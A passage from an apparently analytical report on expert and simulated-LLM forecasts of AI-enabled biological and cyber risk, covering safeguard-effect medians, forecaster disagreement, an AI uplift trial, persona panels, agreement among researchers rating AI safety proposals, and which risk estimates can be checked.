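| Expert 3 | 5% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

The medians fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, but the median expert's reduction is only 20%, because the two medians come from different people. To report a safeguard's effect, organisers should calculate each expert's reduction and then take the median of those reductions.

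Conditional questions can also mislead because the probability of harm if a safeguard exists can differ from the probability if someone introduces it, since governments may act when they see danger coming. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 2% yearly risk, or calm, with a 0.2% risk, and that a screening law would halve the risk in either. If governments pass the law in 90% of dangerous worlds and 10% of calm ones, the average risk is 0.91% where the law exists and 0.38% where it doesn't. A forecaster who answered the literal question would correctly report a higher risk with the law, even though it halves the risk in either world. The institute reduced this problem by asking experts to hold AI's abilities fixed and then consider the safeguards. The funder could reduce it further by asking them to imagine the same world with and without the measure.

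### How far apart the forecasters were

As in the MIT study, the study's charts give 95% intervals for the median, which don't show how much the experts disagree. A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a better idea of the spread. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%.

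These quartiles are 200 times apart. Two forecasters with those estimates could agree that a safeguard would cut the risk by two-thirds and still disagree 200-fold about how many deaths it would prevent, so one might think it a waste of money and the other a bargain. For spending decisions, disagreement about the starting risk may matter more than any disagreement about the safeguard.

The survey also included something rare in this field, a forecast that researchers could check within months. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial with 153 novices. Everyone had access to the internet, and one group could also use AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks:

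| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated how much the AI models would help. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the largest errors, although the groups of forecasters were small enough that this ranking could be partly luck. The trial had only four or five successes in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from AI.

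This matters for safeguards because a filter on an AI model can prevent only the harm that the model adds. If forecasters overestimate how much AI helps people cause harm, they will also overestimate how much harm the filter prevents, even if they correctly estimate what share of that help the filter blocks.

Experts in the earlier study had underestimated how well AI models would do on a test. Most participants thought the models wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Another panel made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating how much AI models would help people. Both errors would occur if experts read too much into test scores, and the cyberattack models also use benchmark results to draw conclusions about real attacks.

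Learning the trial's result changed the forecasts of an outbreak only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but people had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and seeing other people's forecasts can narrow the spread by itself.

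The 15 people who best predicted the trial also disagreed about the outbreak. Their quartiles were 0.01% and 0.725%, still more than 70 times apart. Parry and colleagues had in effect given their panel good seed questions, closely related to the question of interest, but the answers did little to settle that question.

### Panels of simulated experts

Because human panels are slow, several teams have tried to replace them with language models. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented personas with cybersecurity backgrounds and had it produce the thousands of estimates needed for their nine risk models. On ransomware, its probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences compound when the risk model multiplies the factors. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage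 from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. A funder that relied on the simulated panel would therefore value the same safeguard far less than one that relied on the human panel, and nobody knows which panel is more accurate.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Each panel had five personas run on one model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, with another AI model as mediator. Because the true risks are unknown, they first tested the panels on known benchmark scores. They showed each panel how various AI agents had scored on cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score, and asked for an estimate of it. For panels using either of these models, estimates correlated with true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark, and the average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores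 gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

These are good results, but part of the correlation is easy to get. One benchmark has three types of task that differ a lot in difficulty, and a simple average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each type, the panels' correlation was only 0.71. Their ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score 39% to 80% of the time. Predicting an AI agent's score from the scores of similar agents is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do when a filter blocks them.

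Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malicious software with AI help, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of the first human panel, and Claude Opus 4.1's came within 13, but it isn't hard to come close to one human panel when the two disagree this much. In the later ransomware study, the simulated panels again matched the humans better on probabilities than on numbers of attackers and attacks. In a study of melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human panel's.

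### Five personas, one model

A panel of five personas would reduce error as much as five experts only if the personas made different mistakes, and there are several signs that they don't.

When Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator shared a summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only fell to 4.4. So the choice of model affects the answer more than the choice of persona. In another test, they replaced the five specialists with five copies of one general forecaster, and the panel's estimates moved by only 2 or 3 points.

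On one question, most of the simulated personas made the same mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but in both simulated panels four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Averaging the answers does not correct a mistake that most of them share. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the panels' answers came close to the humans'.

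Nobody has measured the correlation between the personas' errors on safety questions. If it were 0.9, five personas would be worth about 1.1 independent experts, and a thousand would be worth no more than that. Even the nine different models in Kohli's test were worth only about two. Agreement within a simulated panel therefore mostly shows that the same model tends to give the same answer. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty from the first round and from the gaps between models.

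The ransom question also suggests that simulated panels are better used to prepare for human elicitation and to decide when to repeat it. They are cheap to run, and their written reasons can expose an ambiguous question before the funder takes up weeks of specialists' time. The funder could also rerun them with new evidence to decide whether it justifies asking the human experts again. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing, for example, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11 to 28%.

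### Choosing between safety proposals

Funders often have to choose between research proposals, with no probability to estimate and no later event to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree on such choices. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores separately. The study then measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same problem matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

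| Researcher's judgements included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

A coin toss would correctly predict which of two proposals a researcher prefers 50% of the time. On a typical pair, knowing a colleague's preference made the prediction almost no better, and discussion between the researchers didn't help. A funder that relies on one reviewer for each proposal is therefore close to choosing at random.

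Among confident judgements, agreement rose after discussion. This is a fairer test than the usual one because the researchers had not talked to the people whose scores they were compared with and could not have copied them. But the 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way, and the rise may be due to chance.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that experts agree on 77% of these pairs. The team selected these clear cases because experts agree on them more often, so 77% is not the rate at which experts agree about safety research in general.

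AI models did worse even on the clear cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, and the rest did about as well as chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved at both comparing pairs and scoring proposals one at a time.

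The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. A model that disagreed with them could have better judgement, but the funder would not be able to tell until the projects had run.

### Which estimates anyone could check

Estimates of a defined quantity are easier to check than ratings, but some parts of a risk model are far easier to check than others.

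| Estimate | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a filter blocks | A test before release | Attackers who adapt later |
| How much an AI model helps people with one step | A randomised trial with and without the model | Attackers with more skill or patience than the volunteers |
| Number of attacks per gang | Incident records and security firms' data | Unreported attacks, and the reason for any change |
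| Damage that a safeguard prevents | A comparison of similar places with and without it | Attacks that move from one place to the other |
| Yearly chance of a rare catastrophe | None soon enough to be useful | Almost everything |

Murray and colleagues compare their results with those of other methods, but they note that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to publish predictions of trial results in advance, as Parry and colleagues' forecasters did. They also suggest looking for the effects of AI in data on real attacks. One of their models predicts that once AI models can solve all of a certain benchmark, ransomware gangs will attack substantially more often, enough for security firms to notice. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but a rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI capability because attackers' habits and AI models are changing at the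 same time.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens hardly helps a funder judge whether safeguards work. If the yearly risk of a large epidemic is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, the chance of having no large epidemic in ten years is 88% without safeguards and 96% with them. Because these chances are so close, ten years without an epidemic would be very weak evidence that the safeguards had worked.

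The funder can still check the parts of the estimate. Before a company tests its filter, each expert could predict what share of harmful requests it will block, how many determined testers will get past it within a month, and how many of the people it stops will switch to another AI model. The test would provide the first two answers. For the third, the company could introduce the filter for a random half of its users and see whether attacks fall. It would have to watch for attackers who open new accounts in the unfiltered half, which would make the filter look better than it is.
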